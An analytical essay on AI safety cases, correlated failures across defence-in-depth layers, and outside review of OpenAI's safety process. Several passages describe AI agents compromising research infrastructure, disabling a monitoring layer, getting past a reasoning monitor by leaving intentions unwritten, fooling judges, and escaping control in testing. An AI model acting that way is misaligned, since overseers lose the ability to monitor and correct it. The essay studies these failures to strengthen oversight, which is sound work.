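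They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, throughout development. Both could be right. A team told to argue that its model is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence, and must make a deliberate effort to look for reasons it might be wrong.

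OpenAI's guidelines meet part of this objection, because they apply during training and cover decisions such as what graders can see. The November process covers more of a model's life. Feakins and colleagues would probably still object to a separate document for each stage, since they criticise an earlier proposal that splits off a "pretraining safety case". A decision in early training can cause a failure that appears only in use, and reviewers of one stage may not think to ask about it.

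The comparison with aerospace engineering has a weakness. An aerospace engineer can calculate how a thicker blade affects an engine's strength, but nobody can calculate how a change in training data affects a model's honesty. A reviewer therefore learns less about a finished model from a careful record of training decisions than about an engine from the equivalent record. The training record is still useful because it can give a reviewer grounds for suspicion that no clean test would remove, for example if it shows that graders could see the model's reasoning or that a tenth of the training tasks rewarded cheating.

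### Layers that fail together

OpenAI calls its general approach defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. If three layers each miss 1 in 100 failures, and they miss independently, only one failure in a million gets past all three.

Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all three layers in a fraction c of failures, and that otherwise each layer independently misses a fraction p. The share of failures that get through is

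c + (1 − c)p³

With p at 1 in 100 and c at 1 in 1,000, the result is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times worse than before. Making every layer ten times better, or adding a fourth layer with the same weakness, barely changes the result, because nearly everything that gets through does so through the shared cause.

Developers would hardly notice this shared cause if they tested the layers one at a time. In a test with 10,000 planted failures, each layer would miss about 110 instead of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. Sending the same 10,000 failures through all three layers together would reveal the shared cause, because about ten would get through, whereas independent layers would have only a 1% chance of letting even one through. This test needs far fewer planted failures than the three million required to show directly that the combined miss rate is below one in a million,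 but it only reveals shared causes that affect the kinds of failure people thought to plant.

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a program, written separately by students at two universities from the same specification. They ran every version on a million inputs, and 23 of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently.

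Some inputs were harder to handle, and programmers who hadn't copied from each other made mistakes on the same ones, sometimes for different reasons. The tenfold excess comes from one small problem and shouldn't be applied to AI safeguards as a constant. But it shows that keeping teams apart isn't enough to make their failures independent. Butler and Finelli later concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish independence at the level aircraft need. That conclusion is harder to dispute when the best available experiment found that failures weren't independent.

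Leonard Dung and Florian Mai raised the same issue for AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). They compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, or conditions under which a technique may fail to keep a system safe, to see how much the techniques' failure modes overlap. If all the techniques had the same failure modes, combining them would add no protection. For example, training on human ratings and training on another model's ratings both reward whatever the judge approves of, so a model that has learned to fool judges might defeat both. This kind of analysis can show where two techniques are likely to fail together, but not how often they will.

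OpenAI's layers could also fail together. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the monitored model, the monitor that reads its actions and the models that attack the sandbox all learned from similar data, they may have similar blind spots. A model that doesn't write down what it intends could look honest in an alignment test and also get past a monitor that reads its reasoning. And a model that breaks into the systems that run the monitoring, much as agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, could disable that layer while getting through another.

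Some of OpenAI's changes address this directly. It has removed shared services that might have been vulnerable, and it designed its network controls so that compromising one service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. The detectors that check a model's internal activity may catch something that its written reasoning leaves out. Cutting a whole computing cluster off from the internet works differently from training a model to be honest, just as a reactor's hard-wired backup works differently from its software. These layers are less likely to share a weakness than three AI monitors with different instructions, though the July and September incidents show that isolation can fail too.

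Even layers that draw on different evidence can share a weakness. A patient who plays down his symptoms may fool both the triage assistant and the nurse who phones him.

### Who judges the evidence

Supporters of safety cases can point out that they make companies more accountable. Without a safety case, a company that releases a harmful model can say afterwards that it tested the model carefully. A safety case records before release what the company believed, why, and who agreed, so if an incident contradicts the claim, investigators can find the step in the argument that failed and the people who accepted it.

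A safety case might have helped before the July attack. It would have had to include the claim that isolation would contain models with reduced safeguards during a hacking test. A reviewer could then have asked what would happen if isolation failed, and learned that monitoring didn't cover every run in which models used tools. But reviewers might have accepted the claim, since people at OpenAI trusted the isolation enough to run the test.

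The obvious problem is that the developer chooses the claims, runs most of the tests, sets the limits and decides whether the evidence is good enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Giving several executives a veto over a training run is stricter, because one doubtful reviewer can stop it. But if the reviewers all read the same document, written by the team that wants to proceed, they can all miss what it leaves out, so these layers of review can also fail together.

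California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is partly about who gets to see the evidence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major AI lab has found.

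OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, which is some evidence that its internal checks can stop a valuable product. But the public hears about the models a company withholds and seldom about those that narrowly passed. To judge how strict the checks are, outsiders would need the failure rates for both GPT-6.1 Astra and the models OpenAI released, along with the limits OpenAI set before testing them.

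The four outside organisations that OpenAI brought in in November could supply some of this. Their first assessments are meant to complement the company's safety cases, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Feakins and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, which covers development as well as finished models.

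Apollo, one of the assessors, can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help outsiders find their own blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

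OpenAI has since proposed that the industry work this way. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

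Even measuring when a model crosses a threshold would be difficult. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the values because OpenAI calculated them on internal code.
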